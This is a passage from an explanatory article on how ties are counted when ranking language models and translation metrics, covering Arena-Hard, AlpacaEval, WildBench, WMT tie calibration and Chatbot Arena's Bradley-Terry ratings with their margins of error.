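| WildBench, with a 500-character margin | +5 | 0 | X |

X ranks first on Arena-Hard because its three clear wins count as nine. If clear wins had double weight instead of triple, X would score 53.8% and Y would lead. The extra weight also reduces the effect of ties on X's score. Each tie is a sixteenth of the total weight in X's score, compared with a tenth in Y's.

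AlpacaEval's order depends on how confident the judge is about small differences. If the judge gave slight winners a probability below about 69%, X would overtake Y. In WildBench, the length rule raises Y's ties from two to four, which removes its lead. The regression in length-controlled AlpacaEval might also lower Y's score, but it would need many more than ten verdicts to estimate the effect of length.

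Neither ranking of X and Y is wrong in itself. X is usually a little worse than the baseline but sometimes much better, while Y is often a little better. Y therefore has the higher plain win rate, but X scores higher on Arena-Hard, which gives more weight to large margins.

### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

All three teams tested their benchmarks against Chatbot Arena's ratings, which come from human votes. Lin and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They used the same 14 models for each benchmark and took ratings based on difficult English prompts. Pearson correlation measures how closely the benchmark scores and the ratings follow a straight line, while Spearman compares only the rankings. Both equal 1 when agreement is perfect.

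| Benchmark and rule | Pearson, top 6 models | Pearson, all 14 | Spearman, all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.925 | 0.965 |
| AlpacaEval, plain | 0.865 | 0.952 | 0.960 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.892 | 0.951 | 0.924 |
| WildBench, no length rule | 0.984 | 0.973 | 0.978 |
| WildBench, 500-character margin | 0.984 | 0.976 | 0.974 |

Lin and colleagues tried margins of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 characters, as well as no length rule, and chose 500 because it gave the highest correlation. But compared with no rule, it improved one measure by only 0.003 and lowered the Spearman correlation by 0.004. Among the top six models, the rule raised the correlation from 0.974 to 0.992 with GPT-4 Turbo as the only baseline and lowered it from 0.985 to 0.973 with Claude 3 Haiku. With so few models, these differences are weak evidence for any margin.

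WildBench's September 2024 leaderboard shows larger effects on rankings, although it uses a different score, an Elo-style rating that combines pairwise verdicts with grades for single answers. According to *WB-Elo Computation*, it converts the grades into comparisons and treats a difference of less than three points as a tie. GPT-4o mini led DeepSeek-V2-Coder by about 17 rating points without length control but trailed by about 11 with it. GPT-4o mini's answers were on average more than 1,000 characters longer.

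Average answer length does not explain every change. Athene-70B and Llama 3 70B wrote answers of similar length, averaging 3,175 and 3,046 characters, but length control lowered Athene's score by about 18 points and Llama's by about 6, putting Athene behind Llama, which it had led.

The evidence for AlpacaEval's length control is mixed. Dubois and colleagues found that it raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, but the increase was just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07). On the 14 models in the WildBench comparison, length control lowered the correlation from 0.960 to 0.924.

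For Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues tested a regression that removes the effects of length and formatting. Against Chatbot Arena ratings adjusted the same way, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.949 to 0.986. The choice of judge made a larger difference. When neither set of results was adjusted, the correlation was 0.705 with Llama 3 70B as the judge and 0.952 with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders let the benchmark separate more model pairs with confidence, but did not improve the ranking. With both orders, the benchmark confidently separated 87.4% of model pairs and the Spearman correlation was 0.932. When the judge saw each pair of answers once, with the baseline first, the figures were 80.5% and 0.947. Some of the loss in separation comes from having half as many verdicts. When the baseline always comes first, a bias towards the first answer shifts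 every model's win rate in the same direction, so it distorts the win rates more than the ranking.

None of these tests varies the value of a tie or the threefold weight separately. High correlations cannot show what effect either has, because the models range from very weak to very strong and almost any sensible rule will put most of them in the right order. Ranking the top six models in the WildBench comparison is a harder test, but six are too few to distinguish between similar rules.

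### Use in 2026

According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, AlpacaEval's official ranking last changed on December 27, 2024, and its top entry is an adversarial "null model", which gives the same answer to every prompt. Researchers still use the benchmark to compare training methods on small models. Wizwand's *Preference Alignment on AlpacaEval weighted gpt4 turbo 2.0*, a collection of published results, includes several from January 2026.

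Length control still matters in those results. Two versions of Llama 3 8B, trained with SimPO and DPO, had plain win rates of 44.1% and 33.9%. With length control, the gap grew from 10 points to 16 because SimPO's answers were shorter. The version of AlpacaEval in the evaluation toolkit EvalScope, *alpaca_eval*, does not support length control, so its users see only the plain win rate.

Arena-Hard has a second version with new prompts. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* lists 500 hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. The dataset on LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page dates from May 2025. Klu recommends Arena-Hard and the human votes on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) as better-maintained alternatives to AlpacaEval. WildBench's ranking dates from September 2024, before all of these updates.

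### A tie as a win for neither side

*Ground, Iterate, Trace*, the 2026 comparison of AI research agents, uses a fourth rule, which counts a tie as a win for neither side. The researchers round the agents' test scores before comparing them because the published results for other agents have only three decimals.

Three of the four ties on FML-bench-Lite, a set of eight machine-learning tasks, involve the same agent, The AI Scientist-v2. It won 56.2% of its comparisons, just behind two agents with 58.3%. If each tie counted as half a win, it would score 59.4% and move into second place. CAR, the researchers' own agent, would stay first, rising from 75.0% to 76.0%.

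Two of The AI Scientist-v2's three ties come from a task on which it and two other agents made no measurable improvement to the starting code. That is a good reason to withhold the credit here, because the half-win rule would still reward each of them. The third tie is with CAR on a task where both improved by 0.014, so half a win each would be easier to justify.

Three entries share a win rate of 40.7% on BioXArena, a set of biomedical tasks. Counting each tie as half a win would separate them, giving 44.4% to MLEvolve, 41.7% to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 40.7% to GPT-5.4. These results come from only nine tasks with one run each, so repeating the experiment could easily change that order.

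## Setting the tie threshold of automatic judges in machine translation

Rounding scores to three decimals, as in the comparison of AI research agents, is one way to decide how close two scores must be to count as a tie. Machine translation researchers have studied this decision in detail. Their automatic judges, called metrics, score each translation, and the translation with the higher score wins the pair. Some metrics produce ties far less often than people do, and others produce them more often.

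The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) regularly ranks metrics by how well they agree with people. In its recent campaigns, expert translators marked the errors in each translation, and the score was the sum of the penalties, typically one point for a minor error and five for a major one. Two translations often get the same score, especially when neither contains an error. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) reports that people gave equal scores to 53% of the English-German pairs in the 2022 campaign, and that both translations were free of errors in 40% of all pairs.

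Metric-X and COMET-22, neural networks that output decimal numbers, tied only 0.7% and 1.3% of the same pairs. MaTESe, which adds up penalties for the errors it finds, tied 71.9%, and GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts GPT-4 for a score, tied 69.6%.

### How Kendall's correlation treats ties

Suppose people and a metric both compare translation systems X and Y on five sentences:

| Pair | Metric's score for X minus its score for Y | Human verdict |
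|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.01 | Tie |
| 2 | +0.02 | X better |
| 3 | −0.03 | Tie |
| 4 | −0.05 | Tie |
| 5 | +0.15 | X better |

For years, WMT measured agreement between metrics and people on single translations with Kendall's rank correlation, which is calculated from counts of pairs. The metric and people choose the same winner on $C$ pairs and opposite winners on $D$. People alone tie $T_h$ pairs, the metric alone ties $T_m$, and both tie $T_{hm}$. Here $C$ is 2, $T_h$ is 3 and the other counts are zero.

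Now suppose the metric declares a tie whenever its two scores differ by 0.05 or less. The first four pairs become ties, so $C$ is 1, $T_m$ is 1 and $T_{hm}$ is 3. WMT used four versions of Kendall's correlation over the years, and they disagree about whether this is an improvement:

| WMT campaigns | Formula | Metric without ties | Metric with ties up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | $\frac{C-D-T_m}{C+D+T_m}$ | 1.00 | 0.00 |
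| 2013 | $\frac{C-D}{C+D}$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2014–2016 | $\frac{C-D}{C+D+T_m}$ | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2021–2022 | $\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_m)}}$ | 0.63 | 0.71 |

When the metric can declare ties, it matches the human verdict on four of the five pairs instead of two. Its score rises only under the last formula, which statisticians call tau-b. The 2013 formula drops every pair that either the metric or the human tied, as Zheng and colleagues did for their 85% agreement figure.

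The 2010 formula counts a metric's tie as if the metric had ranked the wrong translation higher, so breaking ties at random can raise a metric's correlation. When Deutsch and colleagues did this to MaTESe, its correlation rose from −0.459 to about 0.15. COMET-22 had few ties, so the same change raised its correlation by only about 0.005.

Under tau-b, giving tied scores can raise a metric's correlation. If a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, the formula divides by zero, and WMT left such sentences out of the average. A metric could therefore avoid being evaluated on the hardest sentences by tying all their translations. When Deutsch and colleagues sorted Metric-X's scores into a few equal-width bins, its correlation rose sharply as sentences dropped out of the average. MaTESe may have benefited from this unintentionally. It ranked above Metric-X in 2022, with a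 correlation of 0.281 over 773 sentences compared with 0.270 over 1,133, but Metric-X scored 0.296 on the same 773 sentences.

### Pairwise accuracy and tie calibration

Deutsch and colleagues replaced Kendall's correlation with the share of pairs on which the metric and people give the same verdict, including ties:

$$\text{acc}_{eq} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}$$

The 66% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found between GPT-4 and people, with ties included, is the same kind of figure. This kind of figure is simple to interpret and defined for every sentence. But a metric that never ties could not score above 47% on the English-German pairs, even if it matched people's choice in every pair where they preferred one translation.

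Tie calibration removes that handicap by giving each metric a threshold $\epsilon$. Two translations tie if their scores differ by $\epsilon$ or less. The algorithm finds the best threshold as follows:

1. Sort all the pairs by the size of the difference between their scores.
2. Set the threshold to zero and calculate the accuracy.
3. Raise the threshold to the next difference in the list, turn the pairs with that difference into ties, and recalculate the accuracy.
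4. After the last pair, keep the threshold that gave the highest accuracy.

The table shows the search on the five pairs, together with the result that each threshold would give in a comparison of X and Y:

| Threshold | Accuracy | X's wins, ties and losses | X's half-win score | X's share of decisive votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 3, 0, 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 60% | 2, 1, 2 | 50% | 50% |
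| 0.02 | 40% | 1, 2, 2 | 40% | 33% |
| 0.03 | 60% | 1, 3, 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 1, 4, 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 60% | 0, 5, 0 | 50% | None cast |
| Human verdicts | | 2, 3, 0 | 70% | 100% |

Calibration selects a threshold of 0.05. The threshold can also change which system comes first, since X leads at 0 and 0.05 but Y leads at 0.02. With two systems, changing only the value of a tie could not change the order, but changing the threshold can because it changes which comparisons count as ties.

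A threshold also produces ties that can't be combined into a ranking. If three translations score 1, 2 and 3 and the threshold is 1, the first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the third beats the first.

### How the ranking of metrics changed

Deutsch and colleagues ranked 18 metrics on the English-German data. One was an artificial metric that always declares a tie. The table gives the rank of five of them under each measure:

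| Metric | Kendall, 2010 formula | Kendall, tau-b | Accuracy, uncalibrated | Accuracy, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 1 | 4 | 11 (32.5%) | 1 (60.5%) |
| COMET-22 | 2 | 5 | 12 (32.5%) | 3 (59.4%) |
| MaTESe | 16 | 2 | 1 (58.2%) | 4 (58.2%) |
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 15 | 1 | 3 (56.7%) | 6 (57.3%) |
| Always a tie | 18 | 17 | 4 (53.4%) | 18 (53.4%) |

GEMBA-GPT-4 could rank first or fifteenth depending on the formula. Without calibration, a metric that always predicts a tie would have beaten Metric-X and COMET-22 under the accuracy formula, so that formula needs calibration when metrics differ so much in how often they tie.

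Calibration also narrows the range of scores. Any metric can reach 53.4% with a threshold high enough to tie every pair, so the best metric scores only seven points above one whose output doesn't depend on the translations. REUSE, whose tau-b was slightly negative, rose from 31.9% to 53.4% in this way.

### Matching the verdicts or matching the tie rate

Tie calibration sets the threshold that gives the most accurate verdicts, which may not be the one that makes a metric tie as often as people do. In the example, people tied three pairs and the calibrated metric ties four. A threshold of 0.03 would match the human tie rate, but accuracy would fall from 80% to 60%.

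Choosing the tie threshold that maximises accuracy can make an automatic judge declare more ties than people do, because a tie can be the best guess even when it is probably wrong. Suppose that when a metric scores X slightly above Y, people call a tie 45% of the time, prefer X 35% of the time and prefer Y 20% of the time. Declaring a tie on all these pairs maximises accuracy, although people had a preference in 55% of them. An evaluator who wants to match the human tie rate can sort the pairs by the size of their score difference and set the threshold so that the share of pairs below it equals that rate. This lowers accuracy somewhat, but the judge no longer declares more ties than people do.

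Before calibration, the language-model judge GEMBA-GPT-4 tied more often than people in all three language pairs (69.6% against 53% for English-German, 60.1% against 44% for English-Russian and 46.9% against 42% for Chinese-English). Calibration still gave it a threshold of four points on the English-German data, which added more ties, because accuracy rose slightly. Lowering its tie rate to the human level would require finer scores, such as the probabilities that AlpacaEval uses, because a threshold can only add ties.

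Setting a threshold also requires human verdicts on similar material. Deutsch and colleagues set one for the metric BLEURT-20 on the 2021 data and applied it to 2022. For English-German, the metric's accuracy changed by only about 2% in relative terms. The threshold transferred badly for Chinese-English, where people had tied 23% of pairs in 2021 and 41% in 2022, and the best threshold for the 2021 data was close to zero. The same problem is likely when someone evaluating chatbots moves a threshold from mathematics questions to essays.

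### A metric that improved when researchers added noise

*Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) objects that tie calibration favours metrics with continuous scores. Calibration can give such a metric almost any number of ties, but a metric with only a few whole-number scores can't go below a certain number of ties, whatever the threshold.

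They tested this by adding tiny random amounts to the scores of MaTESe and GEMBA-MQM, which outputs error-based scores. The noise broke ties at random but was too small to reverse the order of scores that differed. A fair procedure should rank the noisy versions no higher than the originals.

Perrella and colleagues then removed varying numbers of tied and untied pairs from the 2023 Chinese-English data and recalibrated every metric each time. When the data contained few human ties, the noisy copies scored well above the originals. With no human ties, the noisy copy of GEMBA-MQM would have ranked second and the original second to last. The best threshold for the two original metrics stayed at zero until human ties made up 39% of the pairs, while the thresholds of the continuous metrics kept changing.

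The accuracy formula explains much of this advantage. Let $h$ be the share of a metric's tied pairs that people also tied. If the metric keeps its ties, its accuracy on those pairs is $h$. If coin flips break the ties instead, the metric is wrong whenever people tied and right half the time otherwise, so its accuracy is $(1-h)/2$. Coin flips are more accurate when $h$ is below one third.

Half credit would remove the incentive to break ties at random. The LIMA study gave two judges half a point when only one of them called a tie. Under that rule, a metric that keeps its ties scores $(1+h)/2$ on these pairs, while one that flips a coin scores $1/2$, which is never higher. However, a metric that always declared a tie would score more than 76% on the English-German data.

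Perrella and colleagues recommended against setting the threshold on the test data. Deutsch and colleagues had anticipated that criticism and argued that the comparison stays fair because every metric gets a threshold fitted to the same data. The noisy copies are good evidence against this argument, because the fitting favors metrics that can adjust over those that can't.

Calibrating on separate data does not fully solve the problem either. Perrella and colleagues set the thresholds on a fifth of the test data and measured accuracy on the rest. Continuous metrics did worse when the two parts had very different shares of human ties. They still preferred separate data, and suggested that researchers might eventually fix the thresholds in advance, after studying how large a score difference must be to be meaningful.

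*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) accepts the objection and calls for further work. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) proposes a measure that correlates the differences between scores, and checks it with Perrella and colleagues' deliberately handicapped metrics. This measure needs no tie threshold because it takes into account the size of each difference, however small.

### What the 2025 and 2026 campaigns use

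WMT kept tie calibration. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, including Deutsch, 2025) uses calibrated accuracy to judge metrics on single translations. It follows Perrella and colleagues' separate advice to compare only translations of the same source text, but still calibrates with the 2023 method.

However, the human scoring had changed in two ways that should make ties rarer. For 14 of the 16 language pairs, people rated translations on a scale from 0 to 100, which leaves more room for small differences than adding up a few penalties. They also rated only texts that the systems had translated in noticeably different ways.

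The baseline Sentinel-src uses only the source text, so it gives all translations of a text the same score and ties every pair. Its accuracy is therefore the share of pairs that people tied, which averaged only about 19% over the 14 language pairs with reference translations. Choosing a winner at random for every pair would give an accuracy of about 40%, half of the 81% that people did not tie.

The table compares that baseline with two language models and YiSi-1, which measures how similar a translation is to a human reference:

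| Metric | Agreement on which system is better | Calibrated accuracy on single translations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 48.9% |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 35.2% |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 55.8% |
| Sentinel-src | 0.509 | 19.3% |

Claude 4 was among the best at identifying the better translation system, but on single translations it scored below 40%, worse than random choice. Ties are the most likely explanation. A judge that can tell good systems from bad ones should pick the better translation more often than chance, unless it frequently rates the two as equal. Language models asked for a score out of 100 may often give both translations the same round number, and calibration cannot separate them afterwards. Lavie and colleagues do not attribute the low score to ties, and mention the harder, longer texts and wider range of languages as possible reasons for the year's unusual results.

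The 2026 campaign again collected human scores from 0 to 100, with annotators seeing three translations at once. The task description (WMT, 2026) said metrics would be evaluated on single texts as well as whole systems, but did not yet specify the formula. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track* used tau-b rather than calibrated accuracy for single translations in 2026, so a metric still earned no direct credit for a tie that matched a human one.

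WMT (2026) also introduced a task in which metrics must identify translations that need no correction. A translation counts as error-free if its human score is at least 85 and the annotator marked no errors. Teams that enter a scoring metric choose its threshold themselves before the organisers evaluate it, so nobody fits the threshold to the test verdicts.

In the older data, the most common kind of tie was between two perfect translations. Deutsch and colleagues found that calibration mostly added ties between translations that Metric-X scored highly. They suggested first finding a threshold for perfect translations and then calibrating on the remaining pairs. A metric could then tie two perfect translations without also tying two poor ones whose scores differ by the same small amount.

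### What frequent ties do to a Bradley-Terry ranking

After a threshold turns scores into verdicts, an evaluator can rank the systems by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to those verdicts. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) tested how many ties such a ranking can tolerate when each tie counts as half a win.

One study compared five text-generation models using chrF, a metric based on matching sequences of characters. The metric rarely gave two outputs the same score, so the researchers added artificial ties, raising their probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and running 1,000 trials at each step. The Bradley-Terry ranking kept a correlation of 0.8 with the ranking by average score even when half the comparisons were ties.

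Levtsov and Ustalov also wrote that Bradley-Terry rankings performed poorly when a large share of comparisons were ties, but they were describing a different experiment, in which nine models classified online comments as toxic or harmless. After the researchers rounded every output to yes or no, two models usually gave the same answer, so 88% of comparisons were ties. Even so, the Bradley-Terry scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the models' accuracy, which means the order was nearly right.

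The most accurate model classified 89.5% of comments correctly and the least accurate 75.4%, but their fitted strengths of 0.122 and 0.089 differ by only about 55 Elo points. The many ties on comments that were easy for both models brought their fitted strengths closer.

More ties did not always mean a worse ranking. When eight models sorted film reviews into five classes, about two thirds of the comparisons were ties, but the correlation with accuracy was lower, at 0.69. The outcome also depends on how close the models are and how many comparisons the evaluator collects.

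Artificial ties that fall at random increase the number of comparisons an evaluator needs. If a model wins 70% of its comparisons with another and a random half of all the comparisons become ties, its half-win score drops to 60% and its lead shrinks from 147 Elo points to 70. Only decisive votes help to show which model is better, so the evaluator needs about twice as many comparisons to establish a small lead with the same confidence, or about eight times as many if 88% are ties.

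Random ties, however, do not favour any model. They shrink every margin by the same proportion, so with enough comparisons the order would stay the same unless every comparison became a tie. The experiment therefore measures how well the ranking withstands a loss of data. A threshold on a judge's scores is less neutral because it turns only small wins into ties. Like the swap rule in MT-Bench, it can reverse the order of two models, however many comparisons the evaluator collects.

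## Ties as half-wins on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena applies the half-win rule to human votes. Visitors read two anonymous answers, then vote that the left one is better, the right one is better, they are tied, or both are bad. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 people. The project has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. According to its *FAQ*, Arena still counts a vote in its ratings only if the visitor casts it before seeing the models' names.

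### From Elo updates to a single fit

At its launch in 2023, Chatbot Arena adjusted both models' ratings after every vote, as chess federations do after every game. A model's new rating was

$$R_{\text{new}} = R + K(s - e),$$

where $s$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie, and $e$ is the score that the two ratings predict. The constant $K$, which the leaderboard's code set at 4, limits how far one vote can move a rating. If a model rated 1,200 tied with one rated 1,000, the predicted score for the stronger model was 0.76, so it lost about one point and the weaker model gained one. A tie between equally rated models changed nothing.

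This method gives recent votes more influence than old ones, so the same votes in a different order produce different ratings. Chiang and colleagues noticed that the ratings varied considerably, so at first they shuffled the votes 1,000 times and combined the results. In December 2023, with more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models, they switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once. The average ratings and the rankings hardly changed, but the margins of error, which had been too wide with the shuffled Elo ratings, became more accurate.

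The new method assumes that a model never changes, so Chiang and colleagues began rating the March and June versions of GPT-4 separately. The March version scored 49 points higher. They still counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

### How the code records a tie

To split ties evenly, the programmers doubled the table of votes by placing a copy below the original. They gave the original and the copy separate labels, with 1 for a win by model A and 0 for a win by model B:

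| Vote | Elo result for A | Label in the original | Label in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B is better | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are bad | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The code treats "tie" and "both are bad" votes identically, so a visitor who finds both answers useless has the same effect on the ratings as one who finds both excellent.

Clayton later removed the doubling. The rewritten code gives every vote a result of 0.5, then changes wins for A to 1 and wins for B to 0, so ties and both-bad votes stay at 0.5. It also merges identical records and stores how often each occurred, which reduced about 1.7 million rows to 22,000.

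In December 2025, LMArena released the code behind its current leaderboards as a package called Arena-Rank. The package offers the Bradley-Terry model and an extension that adjusts for features such as an answer's style. LMArena mentions no separate probability for ties in either model. The worked example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* loads 140,000 recorded votes and fits the model to them without removing the ties. This is consistent with counting a tie as half a win, but the example doesn't show what value the code gives a tie.

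Some of the leaderboard's votes now come from people who could not record a tie. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena has turned 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into battles between two random ones since March 2026. Visitors can skip the vote, and Arena discards the skips, so every remaining vote from these chats favors one model. Arena began including these votes in its ratings in May. If people skip when they would otherwise have voted for a tie, the leaderboard now counts some ties as half-wins and, in effect, drops others.

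A tie can also affect the next comparison. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes an interface where a visitor can ask a follow-up question after voting, and two new models answer it. If the vote was decisive, both models receive the winning answer as context. After a tie or a both-bad vote, each receives the earlier answer from its own side of the screen, so they start from different conversations and one may have a better answer to build on. The visitor's vote between them still counts towards the ratings.

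### A half-win is not a probability

The Bradley-Terry model leaves no probability for a tie, because the probabilities of a win and a loss already add up to one. A fit still runs when ties are scored as 0.5.

The leaderboard counts a tie as half a win in the likelihood. If A beats B with probability $p$, each vote multiplies the likelihood by $p^s(1-p)^{1-s}$, where $s$ is 1 for a win by A, 0 for a win by B and 0.5 for a tie. A tie therefore contributes a factor of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This factor cannot be the probability of a tie, because for two equal models the factors for all three outcomes are 0.5, which would add up to 150%.

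Dividing each of the three terms by their sum would turn them into proper probabilities and give Davidson's model with its tie parameter fixed at 1. Chatbot Arena leaves out this division, so its ratings cannot predict how often two models will tie, unlike the explicit tie models that Ameli and colleagues fitted to Arena votes.

Counting a tie as 0.5 is therefore a choice, and other projects handle ties differently. Evalica lets users change the weight of a tie. Scorio, a package that ranks models by their results on test problems, records a tie when two models both solve or both fail a problem, but its Bradley-Terry function ignores those ties. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database of Arena votes, scores an ordinary tie as 0.5 but a both-bad vote as 0, the same as a loss.

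### Smaller gaps between models

If a share $t$ of the votes between two models are ties, and the stronger model wins a share $q$ of the decisive votes, its half-win score is

$$h = \frac{1}{2} + (1-t)\left(q - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

Ties shrink the stronger model's lead over 50% in proportion to their share. The table converts the result into Elo points for the range of tie rates on Chatbot Arena:

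| Share of decisive votes won | Gap with ties dropped | Half-win gap, 20% ties | Half-win gap, 40% ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | 28 | 21 |
| 60% | 70 | 56 | 42 |
| 75% | 191 | 147 | 108 |
| 90% | 382 | 263 | 182 |

When 40% of votes are ties, counting each tie as a half-win shrinks the rating gap between closely matched models by about 40%. The reduction is proportionally larger for uneven pairs. At that tie rate, even a model that wins every decisive vote scores only 80%, which puts it 241 points ahead.

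Arena ratings are therefore easy to misread as chances of winning. A 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 64%, with each tie counted as half a win. If 30% of votes were ties, the leading model would win 49% of all votes and lose 21%, which means it would win 70% of the decisive votes.

The battles without ties that Arena added in 2026 should have the opposite effect and widen the gaps between models. If the ordinary votes between two models split into 50% wins, 20% losses and 30% ties, the first model leads by 108 points. If a third of their votes came from the new battles, and those split in the same ratio as the ordinary decisive votes, the lead would grow to 124 points although neither model had changed. Arena corrects the new votes for two biases, one towards the model on the left and one towards a model from the same company as the earlier answers in the chat. Each correction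 shifts the odds towards one side, so neither undoes the widening.

Head-to-head tables can look inconsistent with the ratings for the same reason. Like MPI-SWS, the older Chatbot Arena code left ties out of its head-to-head charts, but it included them in the ratings beside those charts. Chiang and colleagues show GPT-4 Turbo winning 68% of its battles against the June version of GPT-4. That win rate alone would correspond to a lead of 131 points, but the two models were only 64 points apart in the December 2023 ratings.

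If the 68% excludes ties, and a third of the votes between these models were ties, counting the ties as half-wins would reduce the lead from 131 points to 85. The rest of the difference could come from the models' results against other opponents and from votes cast between the two dates.

### Margins of error

A half-win also changes how uncertain a score is. The usual formula for a percentage treats every vote as the toss of a weighted coin, with a variance of $h(1-h)$. A result of 0.5 is always closer to the average than at least one of the other two results, and ties make the votes less variable than coin tosses with the same average. If $w$ is the share of wins, the average result is $h = w + t/2$ and the average squared result is $w + t/4$. The variance of one vote is then

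$$w + \frac{t}{4} - h^2 = h(1-h) - \frac{t}{4}.$$

The coin-toss formula therefore overstates the variance by a quarter of the tie share. In the example with 50% wins, 20% losses and 30% ties, it gives $0.65 \times 0.35 = 0.2275$. The correct variance is 0.075 lower, at 0.1525, so the usual margin of error would be about 22% too wide.

Doubling the rows causes the opposite error if the software treats the copies as new votes. It then sees 2,000 results where there were only 1,000 votes, and halves the variance of the average. For 1,000 votes in the same example, the three calculations give:

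| Calculation | Effective variance per vote | Lead with 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss formula, one row per vote | 0.2275 | 108 ± 23 points |
| Coin-toss formula, doubled rows | 0.1138 | 108 ± 16 points |
| Correct variance | 0.1525 | 108 ± 18 points |

For two equal models, the doubled rows would give the right margin of error only if half of all votes were ties. Edwards's chess method makes the same assumption when it treats every game as two contests. Fewer than half of the votes on Chatbot Arena are ties, so the doubled rows would make the ratings look more certain than they are.

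Chatbot Arena avoided both errors by resampling. Its code drew votes at random from the original table, allowing repeats, until it had a new table of the same size, then doubled the rows and fit the ratings. It repeated this many times to measure how much the ratings varied. Because the doubling came after the draw, the two halves of a tie always stayed together and were not treated as separate evidence.

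Clayton had to preserve this property when merging identical records. An early attempt drew from the merged records, so it kept or discarded all copies of a result together and produced very different margins. The final version draws a random count for each record, which is equivalent to drawing the votes one by one.

Robust standard errors do the same with a formula. In the two-model case, they replace the assumed variance $h(1-h)$ with the variance of the actual results. Chiang and colleagues compared this method with resampling in a simulation and chose it because its intervals were narrower in large samples. LMArena's Arena-Rank also uses a formula instead of resampling.

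The case for the first model is about equally strong whether ties are counted as half-wins or dropped, even though half-wins give a smaller margin. Dropping the 300 ties in the example raises the lead to 159 points and its margin to 28, increasing both by about half.

### Dropping ties changes how much each opponent counts

On a leaderboard with many models, dropping ties also changes how much each opponent affects a model's rating. Opponents that a model has met more often affect its rating more, and the pairings on Chatbot Arena are very uneven. Chiang and colleagues deliberately collected more votes on models of similar strength. Their chart lists 3,053 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1, but only 106 between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 7B.

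To offset this, they divide the weight of each vote by the probability that the site would choose that pair, so a vote on a rare pairing counts for more than a vote on a common one. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar policy of showing new and leading models more often, then reweighting the votes so that the choice of pairings does not bias the scores.

Those weights correct for how often two models meet but not for how often their battles produce a winner. For example, a model M might have 1,000 votes against each of two rivals, whose ratings are settled at 1,200 and 1,000. M's rating would be 1,150 based only on its decisive votes against the stronger rival, and 1,050 based only on those against the weaker one. If both rivals count equally, M's rating is 1,100.

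If half of the votes against the stronger rival are ties, but only a tenth of those against the weaker one, dropping ties leaves 500 votes against the first and 900 against the second, and M's rating falls to 1,085. Under the half-win rule, all 2,000 votes count and M's rating is 1,111, because its frequent ties with a stronger model count in its favor.

An evaluator who drops ties can restore the balance by dividing each vote's weight by the probability that the pair meets and produces a winner, which would return M's rating to 1,100. The balance wouldn't have mattered if M's results against both rivals had implied the same rating.

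Reweighting cannot supply missing comparisons. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena had stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, most of them without announcement. They argue that such removals can violate the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model and make the rankings unreliable. They also found that on some days, models from OpenAI or Google appeared at up to ten times the highest rate for models from the Allen Institute for AI.

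### Two votes decide first place

Small changes in the data can matter at the top of the leaderboard. The 0.003% of votes with which Huang and colleagues changed the top model amounted to two votes out of 57,477. In both, a visitor had preferred a much weaker model to GPT-4-0125-preview. One asked how to make a Python package and chose Vicuna-13B, and the other asked for C++ project ideas and chose StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Without those two losses, GPT-4-0125-preview moves from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview. (Huang and colleagues sometimes give the opposite order, but removing a model's losses cannot push it down.)

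One study that removed votes to change the human rankings counted ties as half-wins, as Chatbot Arena did. None of the votes its method removed was a tie. A vote's effect on a rating depends on how far the result is from the predicted score. For a model with a predicted score of 0.9, that difference is 0.9 if it loses but only 0.4 if it ties. A search for the most damaging votes will therefore find surprising losses before surprising ties.

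Removing two carefully chosen votes is an extreme test, so Huang and colleagues also removed votes at random. When they removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the same model stayed in first place in 77 of 100 trials. In the same test on the eight other data sets, which included MT-Bench and professional basketball, first place never changed. The Chatbot Arena result reflects how close the two GPT-4 versions were more than it reflects human votes in general. When they left out all battles involving the second-placed model, changing the leader required removing 38 votes instead of two.

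Dropping ties would remove between a fifth and two fifths of the votes, with more removed from some pairs than from others. If removing a random 1% of votes changed the leader in 23 of 100 trials, the choice of tie rule could easily decide which model ranks first in the same data.

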